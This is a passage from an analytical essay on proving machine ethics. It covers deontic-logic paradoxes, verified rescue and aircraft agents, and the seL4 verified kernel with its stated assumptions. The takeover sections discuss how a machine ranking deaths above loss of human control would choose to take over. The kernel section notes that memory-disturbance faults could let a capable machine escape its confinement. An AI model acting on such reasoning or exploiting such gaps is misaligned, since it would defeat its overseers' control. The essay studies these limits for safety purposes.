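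Rewriting line 3 in the style of line 2, as ○(¬s → ¬t), doesn't solve the problem. The new line would add nothing to line 1, although the English sentence plainly does, because it already follows from ○s. If s is true, then "if not s, then not t" is automatically true. Rewriting line 2 in the style of line 3, as s → ○t, fails for a similar reason, because it follows from the mere fact that Jones doesn't operate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* names Ernst Mally as the first to try building conditional duties from a plain "ought" and a plain "if … then", and counts a similar attempt by Georg Henrik von Wright in 1951 as a failure.

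The contradiction is dangerous for a robot that acts on proofs. In ordinary logic, one can prove a sentence by supposing its opposite and deriving a contradiction. Once lines 7 and 8 are both available, every supposition leads to a contradiction, so every sentence has a proof, including "R1 may end H1's life support". A prover could find a valid proof of that sentence, a proof checker would accept it, and R1 would have its permission because a surgeon had skipped an operation. The prover could also prove that the act is forbidden, but a robot that needs only a proof of permission would not have to look for that.

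### What later logics do about violated duties

In logic, a contrary-to-duty obligation is a duty that applies when somebody has violated another duty. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* gives a more everyday example: you ought to keep your promise to help a friend, and if you break it, you ought to apologise.

Many later logics replace the plain ○A with a conditional form, O(A/B), for "A is obligatory if B". Jones then has a duty to keep quiet if he doesn't operate and a duty to speak if he does, so the two need not conflict. Bringsjord and colleagues knew in 2006 that some deontic logics could handle such cases, and were working to adapt and mechanise those logics.

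That work has proved hard in general. *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (2023) calls the paradoxes sanity checks for deontic logics and lists many besides Chisholm's. In one, there ought to be no fence, but if there is a fence, it ought to be white. A white fence is a fence, so in standard deontic logic a duty to have a white fence implies a duty to have a fence, which contradicts the ban.

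José Carmo and Andrew Jones have proposed a series of systems for conditional duties since 1997, most recently in 2022. Kjos-Hanssen (2026), in *Classification and deontic explosion for contrary-to-duty obligations*, found an anomaly in the latest one, which can give a student a duty to get a C when a B is available. The example assumes that if the grade is A or B, it ought to be A, and if it is C or D, it ought to be C. In both cases it ought to be A or C, so this also holds if the grade is any of A, B, C or D. In this system a duty survives when the range of options shrinks, as long as someone can still fulfil it. So if the grade is B, C or D, it ought to be A or C, and since A is no longer an option, it ought to be C.

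The same reasoning applies in the ward if we replace the four grades with a strong painkiller, a moderate one, a weak one and none. If the strong drug runs out, R2 has a duty to give the weak one and withhold the moderate one.

Kjos-Hanssen also proved that the strongest version of the 1997 system allows only three kinds of finite model: one with no duties, one with trivial duties, and one in which the only duty is to avoid a single forbidden possible world. The intensive-care example has three bad outcomes, so a code that forbids all three would not fit any of these models.

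Kjos-Hanssen checked these results in Lean, a proof assistant. The optimist can take some comfort that formal methods exposed the defects before anybody put a robot with them in a hospital ward. But the defects remained for years in published systems that specialists had designed for this purpose. Kjos-Hanssen quotes Jaap Hage's view that one logic can't easily handle both reasoning about the ideal and reasoning about what to do in the real world, unless it has a separate part for each.

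Gupta and colleagues are more optimistic and say their approach resolves the old paradoxes simply. They use answer set programming (ASP), in which a program computes the sets of facts that satisfy given rules. They treat a duty as a constraint that excludes any world where it is not fulfilled, and a program can include or leave out particular norms. Somebody still has to decide which norms to leave out after a violation, and for a hospital robot that decision is part of the ethical code.

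Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola (2021) take another approach in *Automated argument adjudication to solve ethical problems in multi-agent environments*. They consider a machine that receives conflicting reports from other machines and must make an ethical decision. They want a reasoner that can resolve contradictions, or keep working despite them where necessary, and that can withdraw a conclusion when new information defeats it. This would stop one broken rule from making every action permissible. It also changes what a proof establishes, because the premises now carry probabilities or degrees of strength. R2 might prove that the drug is permissible given that H2 is probably not allergic to it, but H2 could still have an allergic reaction.

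### Speed, and places without a code

The researchers also admit that speed is a problem. Proofs tend to take longer in more expressive logics, and the researchers expect their method to need rich mixtures of logics. But they estimate that code, general truths and local facts would together come to no more than four million formulas. They say that machines in 2006 could already reason over that many formulas fast enough, and that theorem provers were still getting faster.

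The figure of four million offers limited reassurance, because a proof search can be slow even with few formulas. From just two premises, that there is a moment now and that every moment has a later one, a prover can keep deriving later moments forever. The researchers plan to translate their logics into first-order logic, the standard logic of "for every" and "there is", because the best provers are built for it. But as Bringsjord and colleagues acknowledge in the 2021 paper, no general procedure settles every question about what follows in first-order logic. When a prover has run for ten seconds without a result, there is not always a way to tell whether it needs another second or will never finish.

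The decidable logic of the hospital example avoids this difficulty by guaranteeing an answer, but the answer could still come after H1 stops breathing. A proof may also need replacing when the local facts it relied on change. A floor plan stays accurate for years, but a pulse reading is out of date after a few seconds. Overseers could prove some permissions in advance, such as a standing permission to restart a failed ventilator, which would probably cover most emergencies but not those nobody foresaw.

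The researchers say their approach cannot work for every robot in every environment. Some domains may have no ethical code, and if humans cannot formulate one for a robot, the method is "impotent". They strongly recommend that nobody build robots for life-or-death situations unless ethicists and computer scientists can state the governing principles in clear English or another natural language. Where the principles cannot be stated, "all bets are off", and the researchers would not be surprised if Joy's vision came true.

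This candid concession covers more than it may have seemed to in 2006. The researchers had in mind robots with one job, in one building with one floor plan. A general-purpose assistant that drafts contracts and controls laboratory equipment has no single domain for which ethicists could write the rules. The researchers' recommendation also works only if people follow it.

### Precluding disaster and making good behaviour likely

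The researchers speak both of precluding doomsday scenarios and of maximising the probability of certifiably ethical behaviour. These are different goals, because precluding a scenario means ensuring that it never happens, whereas the highest probability that available methods allow could be 99.99 per cent or 60 per cent.

Even at the higher figure, a hospital with many robots should expect some lapses. Suppose it has 100 robots, each with a 99.99 per cent chance of behaving certifiably well on any given day, and their failures are independent. The chance that all of them do so every day for a year is about 2.6 per cent. Most of the lapses would be minor, such as a late painkiller. But anyone who claims to have precluded a takeover has to show that none of the lapses could lead to one, and a high average does not show that.

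"Certifiably ethical" also means ethical according to the installed code. With J in force, R1 ought to end H1's life support, so ending it is permissible and R1 can produce the proof. R1's behaviour would therefore be certifiably ethical even though it killed her. A better code could still fail to prevent a takeover in which each step is permissible, such as the gradual dependence in Joy's essay.

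The two aims are compatible if they apply to different things. A proof can rule out a bad outcome within the model, where the actions term and delay are the only misdeeds and every robot obeys. Probability applies to how well the model matches the hospital, including its sensors, staff and wiring. To estimate that, engineers have to run the robots on many cases and count the failures, which is the method Bringsjord told his 2006 audience would get them killed.

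## A rescue robot whose choices were verified but whose results were not

In 2014 researchers at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory built a small robot to rescue other robots, ran it repeatedly and counted its failures. A year later one of them, Alan Winfield, worked with two computer scientists at Liverpool to prove theorems about the same design. We can therefore compare what they proved with what a physical robot did, which we can't do with the hospital example.

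The design is a checking layer with a forerunner in weapons research. Dennis and Fisher (2018), in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, credit Ronald Arkin's group at Georgia Tech with the first working example, an "ethical governor" for autonomous weapons. When the weapon's control program proposed to use lethal force, the governor intercepted the order, put the facts of the situation into logical form, and compared them with prohibitions and obligations. It vetoed any order that broke a prohibition or left an obligation unmet. If the order passed, the governor looked for the weapon, targeting pattern and release position most likely to hit the target with the least harm to bystanders.

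Arkin's group called accurate target recognition "a major assumption" of their research, and in their case studies they gave the governor the relevant facts in advance. If the sensors mistook a school bus for a tank, a governor that applied the laws of war perfectly could still approve attacking it.

### How the robot chooses

Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, wanted a robot that would step in to help someone about to walk into a hole, which a veto alone cannot do. They gave it a "consequence engine", a program that simulates each action open to the robot and predicts what will happen to everyone nearby. The engine scores each prediction for danger: 0 for safe, 4 for a low-speed collision and 10 for a fall into the hole.

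In their example, a robot and a human are both heading for a hole, and the robot has four possible actions.

| Robot's action | Robot's score | Human's score | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 | The robot is safe, the human falls |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall |
| Ahead and right | 4 | 4 | The robot collides with the human |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | The robot is safe, the human falls |

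If the human is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot picks an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise it picks the action least dangerous for the human. Here it moves ahead and to the right and bumps into her, although it could have stayed safe by standing still. The researchers note the resemblance to Asimov's First Law but do not claim that an ethicist would call the robot ethical.

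Unlike the hospital robots, this robot has no list of duties. In Robohub's *how ethical is your ethical robot*, Winfield explains that a simulation can estimate consequences, but it is much harder to work out how to build a robot with deontic (duty-based) ethics.

### Thirty-three runs with two people in danger

The team tested the engine on e-pucks, small, simple robots, and used other e-pucks to play the humans. The hole was a 60-centimetre square that existed only in software. The robots playing humans could not detect it and drove straight at it, but they steered away from obstacles, so the rescuer could divert one by getting in its way. Every half second, the engine simulated about 30 possible actions, each ten seconds into the future.

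On its own, the robot always avoided the hole. With one "human" in danger, it diverted that human every time. The team then added a second human, equally far from the hole, and ran the experiment 33 times. The robot saved one of them in 16 runs, both in 3 and neither in 14.

The robot usually had time to save one of the two people. Winfield (2014), in *on internal models part 2 ethical robot*, describes videos of the failures in which the robot started towards one person, detected the other almost immediately, changed course, and reached neither in time. He calls this dithering. The team had left out a rule for choosing between two people in equal danger because they thought ethicists should write it. When the robot did save someone, it was often because a small difference in starting times or positions made one danger show up first.

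The robot followed its rule each time it changed course, since both humans were in equal danger. The harm came from the sequence of choices, which the rule does not cover.

The experimental setup also made the robot's task easier. A motion-tracking system supplied everyone's position, and the researchers had programmed the map in advance. The engine assumed that the humans would keep moving in a straight line at the same speed. They didn't quite do this, but the engine restarted its predictions from their actual positions every half second, so its errors stayed small.

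### The same robot on a grid

Model checking needs a finite number of states, but a robot on a real floor can be in infinitely many positions. So Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, rewrote the engine and moved it to a five-by-five grid with the hole in the middle. The robot and two humans start along one side. At each step, the robot can move to any square, and each human has a 50 per cent chance of moving towards the hole. The team's model checker runs the actual program through every possible execution, so nobody has to trust a separate description of the program, although the check still relies on the grid as a description of the world.

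The checker confirmed that the robot always reaches its goal. The team also tried to prove that no human ever falls, but failed because humans sometimes do, even on the grid. Sometimes the hole lies between the robot and a human who is about to step into it, and the robot would fall in before it reached her.

They then proved something weaker. If the robot believes that a human is in danger and that it has a safe path to her, it never comes to believe that she has fallen. This holds for both humans. A belief here is a statement stored in the program, and the simulated grid supplies these statements correctly. A physical robot gets them from sensors, so the theorem could still hold if the robot lost track of a human and she fell into the hole.

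The team also exported their model to PRISM, a model checker that calculates probabilities. In the model, Human 1 never falls, and Human 2 falls with a probability of 0.71875.

So human 2 falls in about 72 per cent of cases. The theorem about rescues applies to her too, but it guarantees nothing for a human whom the robot cannot safely reach. The robot's first move always takes it to the far corner, the safe square nearest its goal, before either human is close enough to the hole for it to detect any danger. From that corner, the hole blocks its way to human 2 whenever both humans need help at once.

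Dennis and colleagues call this an artefact of their set-up and say that choosing randomly among suitable squares would have given a different result. But they also list the underlying weakness among the engine's limits. The engine simulates only one action at a time, so it cannot detect when a harmless move now will leave the robot with only bad options later.

In the grid model, human 1 never falls, so at least one human always survives. That guarantee did not hold for the e-pucks in the laboratory, where the robot lost both humans in 14 of 33 runs (42 per cent). The team blames the crude grid, on which the robot can cross the whole world in one step, and differences in how the humans move.

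### Checking the engine without a world

The team left the world out of the model. They gave the engine four abstract actions and let the checker assign each one any combination of four predictions: human in the hole, robot in the hole, human in a collision, and robot in a collision. That makes 16 possible combinations for each action and 65,536 for the four actions together.

They proved that the engine selects an action that it predicts will put a human in the hole only if it predicts the same for every other action. They also proved that it sacrifices the robot only if each alternative would put the human or the robot in the hole or involve the human in a collision. These results don't depend on grids, floors or how people walk.

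The proofs establish that the machine takes the best option it knows of, according to its own predictions and somebody's ranking of results. Proving what happens to the people would also require a world model that is accurate, so that the predicted effects occur, and complete, so that it leaves out no effect that matters. Without such a model, the engine could choose correctly by its own predictions and still fail to save human 2.

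Even the proof about choice does not cover every case. The engine adds up the scores of all the humans affected, to reduce the number harmed. With the 2014 scores, three gentle collisions would total 12 and one fatal fall 10, so the engine would let someone fall rather than bump into three people. The checker did not test this case because it attached each kind of prediction to an action at most once.

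### An aircraft with no good options

Dennis and Fisher had already verified choices of this kind for a machine that cannot simply stop. *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2013) describes a decision-making program, or agent, for an unmanned aircraft. The agent normally follows plans that comply with the Rules of the Air. If no plan applies, or the plan it tried has failed, it requests alternatives from a route planner. Each alternative comes with a list of the ethical concerns it might violate, ranked by gravity, and the agent picks the plan whose violations are least grave. Arkin's governor would have vetoed a plan that broke a prohibition, but an aircraft running out of fuel has to land even if every available plan breaks one.

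In one scenario the fuel is low and the planner finds three places to land:

- A field with power lines risks damage to critical infrastructure (4), a collision with objects on the ground (3), a breach of the low-flying rule (2) and damage to the aircraft (1).
- A field with people in it risks hitting them (5) and breaching the low-flying rule (2).
- An empty public road risks damage to critical infrastructure (4) and a breach of the low-flying rule (2).

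The agent rejects the field with people because it carries the most serious risk. The other two plans each involve a violation of rank 4, but the one with power lines also involves a violation of rank 3, so the agent lands on the road.

The researchers ran their proofs on a different scenario, in which another aircraft approaches head-on and fails to give way. Using a model with 54 states, they proved four properties, each in less than half a minute. Together, these proofs show that the agent chooses a plan that violates a concern only when every other plan it has not yet tried violates one at least as grave. In *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016) carefully state that the agent chooses, "to the best of its beliefs, the most ethical available plan".

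The researchers wrote the alternative plans and their ethical labels by hand for each scenario. If a road is labelled "empty" but a cyclist is coming round the bend, choosing the road still satisfies the theorem, even though the label is false. If the planner overlooks an empty field nearby, the field is not among the options the robot can choose from.

The ranking can also be wrong, and as with the hospital's codes, a proof would not reveal the error. In a third scenario, the brakes fail on the runway. The paper's text ranks a collision with a manned aircraft as the gravest outcome, 4, and damage to the agent's own aircraft as the mildest, 1. The program printed in the paper reverses these numbers. Under the paper's definition of the ranks, that program would send the aircraft straight ahead into the manned one. The agent in the paper turns left, away from people, so the printed numbers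 are probably a slip.

The researchers assume that the designer knows every context the aircraft can be in, and that the aircraft is in only one at a time. They leave open whether the method scales.

### Which ethical properties anyone can specify

After a decade of this work, Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, asked what such proofs should aim to show. Ideally, a proof would show that a machine always does the right thing, but they think "the right thing" may be impossible to formalise, partly because people disagree about the right answer to many dilemmas. They identify two kinds of property that people can specify.

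A proof can show that a program applies its ethical theory correctly, as the theorems about the engine and the aircraft do. A model checker did the same for a later governor that ranked a robot's tasks by Asimov's laws, showing that it broke the Third Law only when every alternative broke the First or the Second. Dennis and Fisher note that this did not show that Asimov's laws match anyone's values.

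The other is that the rules give the right answer in scenarios where people agree on what that answer is. For example, an aircraft should land on a public road only if there is no empty field.

They explain the need for this second kind with the example of a smart home that would not evacuate people. Its program followed the principle of double effect, which comes from Catholic theology and forbids using a bad effect as the means to a good one. The designers gave the lights being on a value of −1, because lights use energy, and people being safe a value of +10. In a fire at night, people would need the lights on to see their way out. Having the lights on would then be a bad effect used as the means to a good one, so the program ruled out the evacuation.

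The program reasoned correctly, but the people who wrote the model had not noticed what the principle implied. Dennis and Fisher think many others would have missed it too. The designers could not agree on a repair. They now lean towards counting the energy as a further consequence of the lights, so that it is no longer on the causal path to safety.

Checking scenarios is a good way to catch such mistakes, but, as with testing, somebody has to think of each scenario first. The checker can then cover every variation within it, such as day or night.

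### Longer rule sets

Rules for a care robot can each look sensible and still conflict. Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, describe a robot that must call emergency services within two minutes of a smoke alarm. It must also call for help if it finds its user on the floor, but if the user refuses help, it must not call for four minutes. Suppose the user falls and refuses help, and the smoke alarm goes off a minute later. The robot must then call within three minutes of the refusal but may not call for four. A model checker finds this conflict before anybody builds the robot. Cutting the ban to one minute removes the conflict, because the robot then always has time to call after an alarm.

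Other researchers apply such rules while the robot is working. De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, wrote nine rules for a robot that helps diabetic patients with exercise and diet. A separate program monitors the robot and steers it back within the rules. The program caused negligible delay in simulation and on a real robot, which eases the worry about speed in the hospital example, at least for nine rules. It still needs correct facts, such as whether a patient has stopped exercising because she is tired or hurt.

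Drechsler and Plump (2026), in *Formal Raising*, rank properties such as protecting life above others such as telling the truth, much as the aircraft agent does. If two actions violate exactly the same properties, their program reports a tie so that a person can decide, which is better than dithering if there is time to ask. They also concede that a program can reason correctly and still bring about the wrong result if its predictions are wrong. For example, their program can avoid manipulating people only if something else has correctly labelled an action as manipulative.

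### A takeover as a choice and as an outcome

"No takeover" is a statement about outcomes: it has to be true whatever any machine believed or intended.

A proof about choice can still exclude some takeovers. Bringsjord and colleagues wrote in 2006 about malicious robots, and malice is largely a matter of choice. A malicious robot expects an act to give it control, has a better alternative, and still chooses that act. A verified agent that ranked a takeover as the worst harm would not make that choice. The proof would also let engineers concentrate on whether the machine's predictions are accurate, which Dennis and Fisher (2018) want to check separately from its ethical reasoning.

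But the ranking would have to include loss of human control. The Bristol engine scores collisions and falls, and the aircraft paper's basic list covers harm to people, animals, the aircraft and property. A peaceful takeover would involve nothing on either list. If the designers added loss of control but ranked deaths as worse, a machine that predicted many deaths under human rule would have to take over, and the proof would confirm that its choice was correct according to the ranking.

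An optimist could replace the ranking with an absolute veto on any plan that might lead to a takeover, and have the machine stop if no other plan is left. Stopping is safe for many robots, but not for an aircraft in flight or a program that an electricity grid depends on.

The veto also works only on takeovers that the machine predicts. In Joy's story of growing dependence, each step improves people's lives, so an engine that simulates one action at a time would approve them all, just as the robot on the grid moved to the far corner before anyone was in danger. To exclude such a takeover, the world model has to predict how societies will respond over decades. The Bristol robot had to predict the paths of two small machines for ten seconds, and it could correct its mistakes every half second. Some current proposals for advanced AI call for far more ambitious world models.

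## A verified operating system kernel and the gap between proof and machine

However good its world model is, a machine also has to run its program as the proof assumes. The philosopher James Fetzer argues in *Program verification* (1988) that no proof can guarantee this. He distinguishes algorithms from programs. An algorithm is an abstract procedure, such as "swap any two neighbouring names that are in the wrong order, and repeat until there are none". Mathematicians can prove that this procedure always ends with an alphabetical list. A program, as Fetzer uses the word, is part of a physical machine and causes things to happen in it. Its effects depend on chips, wiring and temperature, which people know about only from observation. He concludes that verification as a completely reliable way to guarantee a program's performance "is not even a theoretical possibility".

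The lift with the corroded relay is an example. Fetzer claims that every proof about a machine is exposed to this kind of failure.

### What the defenders of verification gave up

Fetzer's article in *Communications of the ACM*, a leading computing magazine, infuriated many readers. One letter, printed under the heading *Editorial Process Verification*, denied that the article was serious scholarship and objected that verification had never aimed at an absolute guarantee. Three other correspondents, Bevier, Smith and Young, called verification a physical science that aims to make highly accurate predictions about running programs. They argued that a physical logic gate behaves so much like its mathematical counterpart that the difference does not matter.

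These replies defend verification by giving it a more modest aim. That works for someone who sells software for a bank, but an optimist about takeover can't accept the lesser aim as easily. Bringsjord and colleagues hoped in 2006 to rule out a disaster, and even a highly accurate prediction that none will happen leaves one possible.

The logician Jon Barwise tried to settle the quarrel a year after Fetzer's article. In *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989), he accuses many people in the debate of a "Fallacy of Identification", which means mistaking a mathematical model for the thing it represents. A theorem about a program is a theorem about a model, so it applies to the machine only to the extent that the model fits, and usually nobody can prove the fit. But the same is true of all applied mathematics, and Barwise thought that models of computers were better than most,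 because people build computers and understand them fairly well. He therefore accepted the limit Fetzer had identified but rejected Fetzer's conclusion that verification is wasted effort.

Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, makes a similar point with E = mc², which is a theorem of a physical theory and also describes effects in the real world. He thinks Fetzer's argument succeeds only against someone who claims that verification makes testing unnecessary.

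The comparison with physics makes proofs about computers look a little more reliable than they are, however. Barwise says that if the axioms are nearly true and the world is "continuous enough", the conclusions will be nearly true as well. A surveyor can treat a field as flat, and the Earth's curvature will hardly affect the result. Computers are not continuous in this way. A single wrong bit, a 0 in place of a 1, can turn "this program may not write here" into "this program may write here". Paulson uses the same feature to explain why testing is weak, saying that a computer can resemble a car that drives beautifully but might explode if exactly 26 leaves blew underneath it. For the same reason, a very small error in the model of the hardware can mean that the machine behaves very differently from what was proved.

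### Bringsjord's charge that the objection refutes itself

Bringsjord replied to Fetzer in 2015. He grants Fetzer's insight that physical causes are messy and unreliable, but says that Fetzer's argument refutes itself. According to *When Logic Meets Engineering*, De Mol and Primiero's (2015) introduction to the journal issue containing the reply, the charge is that Fetzer's position rests on the same fallibility that Fetzer attributes to computing. Bringsjord compares such thinkers to a person who uses a rule of inference to argue against that same rule.

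The charge can take the following form:

1. Fetzer holds that a proof about an abstract program cannot guarantee anything about a physical machine, because physical machines can fail.
2. Fetzer and his readers follow his own argument with their brains, which are physical and can fail too.
3. So if the possibility of physical failure is enough to discredit a program proof, it is also enough to discredit Fetzer's argument.

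Fetzer could reply that his argument is valid as an abstract structure, even if someone's brain makes an error in following it. But someone who verifies programs can say the same about a program proof. A reader of Fetzer wants to know whether his conclusion follows, while an engineer wants to know what the machine will do, which a valid proof on paper doesn't establish.

Bringsjord's reply works against Fetzer's strongest wording, because if a method has to be completely reliable, no human reasoning qualifies, including Fetzer's. But Fetzer could have claimed only that a proof leaves some chance of the machine doing something other than what was proved, and that the size of this chance depends on evidence about the machine. He could be 99 per cent confident of that without contradicting himself. This weaker claim is enough for a pessimist to reject a promise that proof will rule out a takeover,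 and it is compatible with Barwise's defence of verification.

The reply also creates a problem for the hospital robots. If reasoning in brains and computers is fallible because both are physical, then the theorem prover that decides whether R1 may act is fallible too. A hardware fault could make it report a proof that doesn't exist.

How much this matters depends on how large the remaining chance is, and that depends on the particular machine. The best evidence comes from an operating system kernel, the software that runs beneath all the other programs on a computer.

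### What the seL4 developers proved

The kernel is the innermost part of an operating system. It decides which program may use the processor and which parts of memory each program may read or change. An error in the kernel can undo the protections of everything that runs on top of it. seL4 is a microkernel, which means its developers kept it as small as they could and left services such as file storage to ordinary programs. Trustworthy Systems, a research group at the University of New South Wales, completed its proof of the kernel in 2009, according to the group's *A Formally Correct Operating System Kernel*.

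The group proved functional correctness, which means that the kernel's code does only what its specification allows. As a simplified example, suppose the specification requires that when a program asks to write to a block of memory, the kernel changes only that block if the program has permission and changes nothing if it doesn't. The proof has to show that the kernel's C code obeys this rule for every possible request and in every state the kernel can reach.

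Such a proof also excludes many errors that the specification has no explicit rule against. A buffer overflow, for example, occurs when a program has room for ten items, writes an eleventh, and overwrites whatever is stored next to them. Attackers have often used this mistake to take over computers. The proof rules it out because overwriting the neighbouring data would produce a result that the specification doesn't allow. The seL4 project lists buffer overflows and memory leaks among the common errors that its proof excludes in this way.

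The kernel had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code, which consists of instructions for one kind of processor. Trustworthy Systems verified 7,500 of the lines of C. The proof took 200,000 lines, or about 27 for each verified line. People wrote it by hand in Isabelle, a proof assistant that checked every step. For comparison, a machine-checked proof of the four colour theorem, a result about colouring maps, took about 60,000 lines.

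Computer checking addresses an older complaint about program proofs. In 1979 DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis argued that mathematicians find mistakes in one another's proofs by reading them, but that proofs about programs are too long and boring for anybody to read. Barwise suggested that automated checking might help. It did for seL4, since hardly anyone would check 3,500 pages of proof by eye. People still have to trust the checker, but they can use it for many proofs.

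The kernel's design, documentation, coding and verification took about 25 person-years, or 300 lines of verified C per person-year. At this rate, a program of a million lines would take more than 3,000 person-years. The estimate is probably too high for a second project, because the 25 years included new research and new tools, and AI systems that write proofs may reduce the effort further. Still, the amount of work involved explains why the developers chose a kernel, where a few thousand lines protect the rest of the system.

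### From the program text to the machine's instructions

The 2009 proof covered C code, so its trusted base included the compiler, which produces the binary code that the processor runs, and the linker, which joins the compiled pieces.

The developers later closed much of this gap. Klein, Andronick and colleagues, in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, describe a proof that the kernel's binary code correctly implements the C code. They did not have to verify the compiler for this. An automatic tool compares the compiler's output with the C code, so if the compiler makes a mistake, the comparison should fail. According to the seL4 project, people who use the kernel in this way no longer need to trust the compiler or the linker, provided they choose moderate optimisation. (Optimisation means rearranging code to make it faster, and heavier rearrangement makes the comparison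 more difficult.)

Klein and colleagues also proved that the kernel enforces access control, so a program can't use memory without permission. Other proofs concern information leaks, in which one program learns another's secrets through an unauthorised route. These results are closer to what users care about than functional correctness is, because a kernel could match a specification that let one program read another's passwords.

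Fetzer's objection still applies to seL4, but to much less of the system. In 1988 a sceptic could question the program text, the compiler, the linker and the hardware. With seL4, a sceptic can question mainly the hardware and the few parts of the kernel that the proof leaves out.

### What the proof takes for granted

The developers publish a list of those parts. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* explains that the assumptions about the machine are written in formal logic, so anyone can see exactly what they are. The table gives the main assumptions, with an example of what could happen if each were false.

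| Assumption | A possible failure |
|---|---|
| The hand-written assembly code is correct. | The kernel switches between two programs and leaves one program's data where the other can read it. |
| The boot code, about 1,200 lines, starts the kernel in a correct state. | A program has a permission from the outset that nobody meant to give it. |
| The kernel manages the processor's caches and its translation lookaside buffer correctly. These hold copies of recent data and memory addresses. | The processor uses an out-of-date copy and lets a program into memory that it has just lost the right to use. |
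| The hardware works as specified, nobody has tampered with it, and it stays within its operating conditions. | An overheated chip produces a wrong result. |
| Devices that access memory directly do so only where they should. | A faulty network card overwrites part of the kernel without going through the processor. |

The developers have reviewed the unverified low-level code by hand. The seL4 project says that it made these assumptions because its resources as a research project were limited, and that other groups have already verified assembly code and low-level hardware management. In principle, people can shorten the list of assumptions but not eliminate it, because a proof about a chip's design still assumes that the factory made the chip to that design.

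Hardware can violate the proof's assumptions without being broken in the ordinary sense. In certain memory chips, the cells are packed so closely that they disturb each other electrically, and a program that accesses one row often enough can change bits in neighbouring rows it has no permission to use. If a neighbouring row holds the kernel's record of who may do what, the program can gain a permission that the kernel never granted. The kernel's code is still correct and the theorem is still true, because the theorem assumes that memory keeps what the kernel stored in it. But software alone can cause this fault deliberately, so estimates of how often memory fails by chance are of little help against an attacker, including a capable machine trying to escape its restrictions.

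Users can also lose the proof's guarantee without noticing. The proof covers particular configurations of the kernel on particular processors, so it no longer applies if somebody switches on an unverified feature or moves the kernel to a processor outside the proof, although the computer will probably seem to work as well as before. This makes it harder to defend the optimist's fourth assumption, that the guarantee survives changes to the machine, because each change to the verified code may also require a change to the proof.

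### A verified kernel under attack

The American defence research agency DARPA tested this approach on aircraft in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme. One project built on seL4 to protect unmanned aircraft, and the programme's final demonstrations used an unmanned version of Boeing's Little Bird helicopter.

Verifying all the helicopter's software would have been far too much work, so the engineers divided it into compartments and relied on the kernel to keep them apart. One compartment ran the camera on ordinary Linux, which has many millions of lines of code. The engineers assumed that an attacker could break into it, so they gave a red team, a group of professional attackers, control of that compartment from the start and challenged it to reach the flight controls. The red team could interfere with software in its own compartment but could not get out.

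This is encouraging evidence for a design in which a small verified part confines a large unverified one. The test was useful mainly because it examined assumptions that no theorem about the kernel covers, such as whether the engineers had set up the permissions correctly. It can't show that those assumptions would survive every attack, because the red team was human and had limited time. The separation also doesn't prevent mistakes within a compartment. If the flight software misjudges the height of a power line, the kernel will carry out the software's commands correctly and the helicopter will hit the line.

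### Where the remaining bugs are

If proof works as its defenders say, bugs in verified systems should turn up in the parts that nobody verified. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca et al., 2017) reports 16 bugs in three verified distributed systems, which run on several computers that have to stay in agreement, for example about the contents of a shared database. Reading code and running tests revealed the bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results to users.

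They found no bugs in the verified protocols, the rules by which the computers reach agreement. Most of the bugs were in the ordinary code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk. The others were in the specifications and the verification tools. A bug in a tool is particularly worrying because it can lead people to believe they have a proof when they have none.

CompCert, a mostly verified compiler for C, is a similar case. Paulson reports that researchers who tested it found bugs in the unverified parts, and he writes that the evidence suggests people don't discover bugs in verified code. This claim rests on experience, so it can't have the certainty of a theorem, but Barwise thought this kind of evidence could justify trust in a model. It also answers Fetzer's charge that verification achieves little, because a team that knows where the remaining bugs are likely to be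 can concentrate its tests there.

The seL4 developers still test their kernel. In March 2025 Paulson described it as fully verified in all its functions, and listed what his colleague Gerwin Klein says there is left to test:

- code in the verified kernel that the proof takes as an assumption
- configurations that nobody has verified
- whether the kernel's functions, as specified, are what people intended
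- speed and other properties that involve time
- how the kernel works together with other software

The third item concerns validation. The fourth would be very important for the hospital robots, because their proofs have to be ready in time.

The developers have also extended the proof since 2009, and it now covers several kinds of processor and many new features. The seL4 project claims that no other operating system kernel has such strong evidence for its security and correctness. The project has an interest in saying so, but the proofs and their assumptions are public, so a rival can check the claim.

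### What a verified kernel can do for a robot

In the hospital example, nobody had shown that every signal to R1's motors has to go through the theorem prover. A kernel like seL4 could supply much of the missing argument. The engineers would put R1's planning program and its checking layer in separate compartments, and give only the checking layer permission to use the motors. The planning program could only send proposals to the checking layer. If the kernel's assumptions hold, the planning program can't reach the motors directly, however capable it is. For that reason, some researchers have proposed putting ethical checks at this level of the machine.

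This would be good support for the optimist's second assumption, that the machine acts only when it has a proof that the act is permissible. It would give almost no support to the first or the third, because the kernel tracks memory and permissions and has no information about patients, money or political power. If the checking layer wrongly approves a harmful email, the kernel will let it be sent unaltered.

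In 1989 Barwise distinguished the correctness of a program from the correctness of a computer system, which also has to do its intended job in the real world, and he saw that the second was harder to prove. A proof would require a model of the system's surroundings and its users, including what they believe, what they want and how well they can use a mouse. By comparison, he wrote, modelling the computer or the solar system "is a piece of cake". He also pointed out that many bugs in finished programs come from situations nobody had anticipated rather than from programming errors.

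People usually improve a model by finding out where it fails. For seL4, they can do this on a test computer and restart it when something goes wrong. Barwise warned that this may be impossible for critical systems such as air traffic control and missile defence, because if the model of the system's surroundings is wrong, people may not survive to correct it.

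## The theorem that no program can decide whether another will do harm

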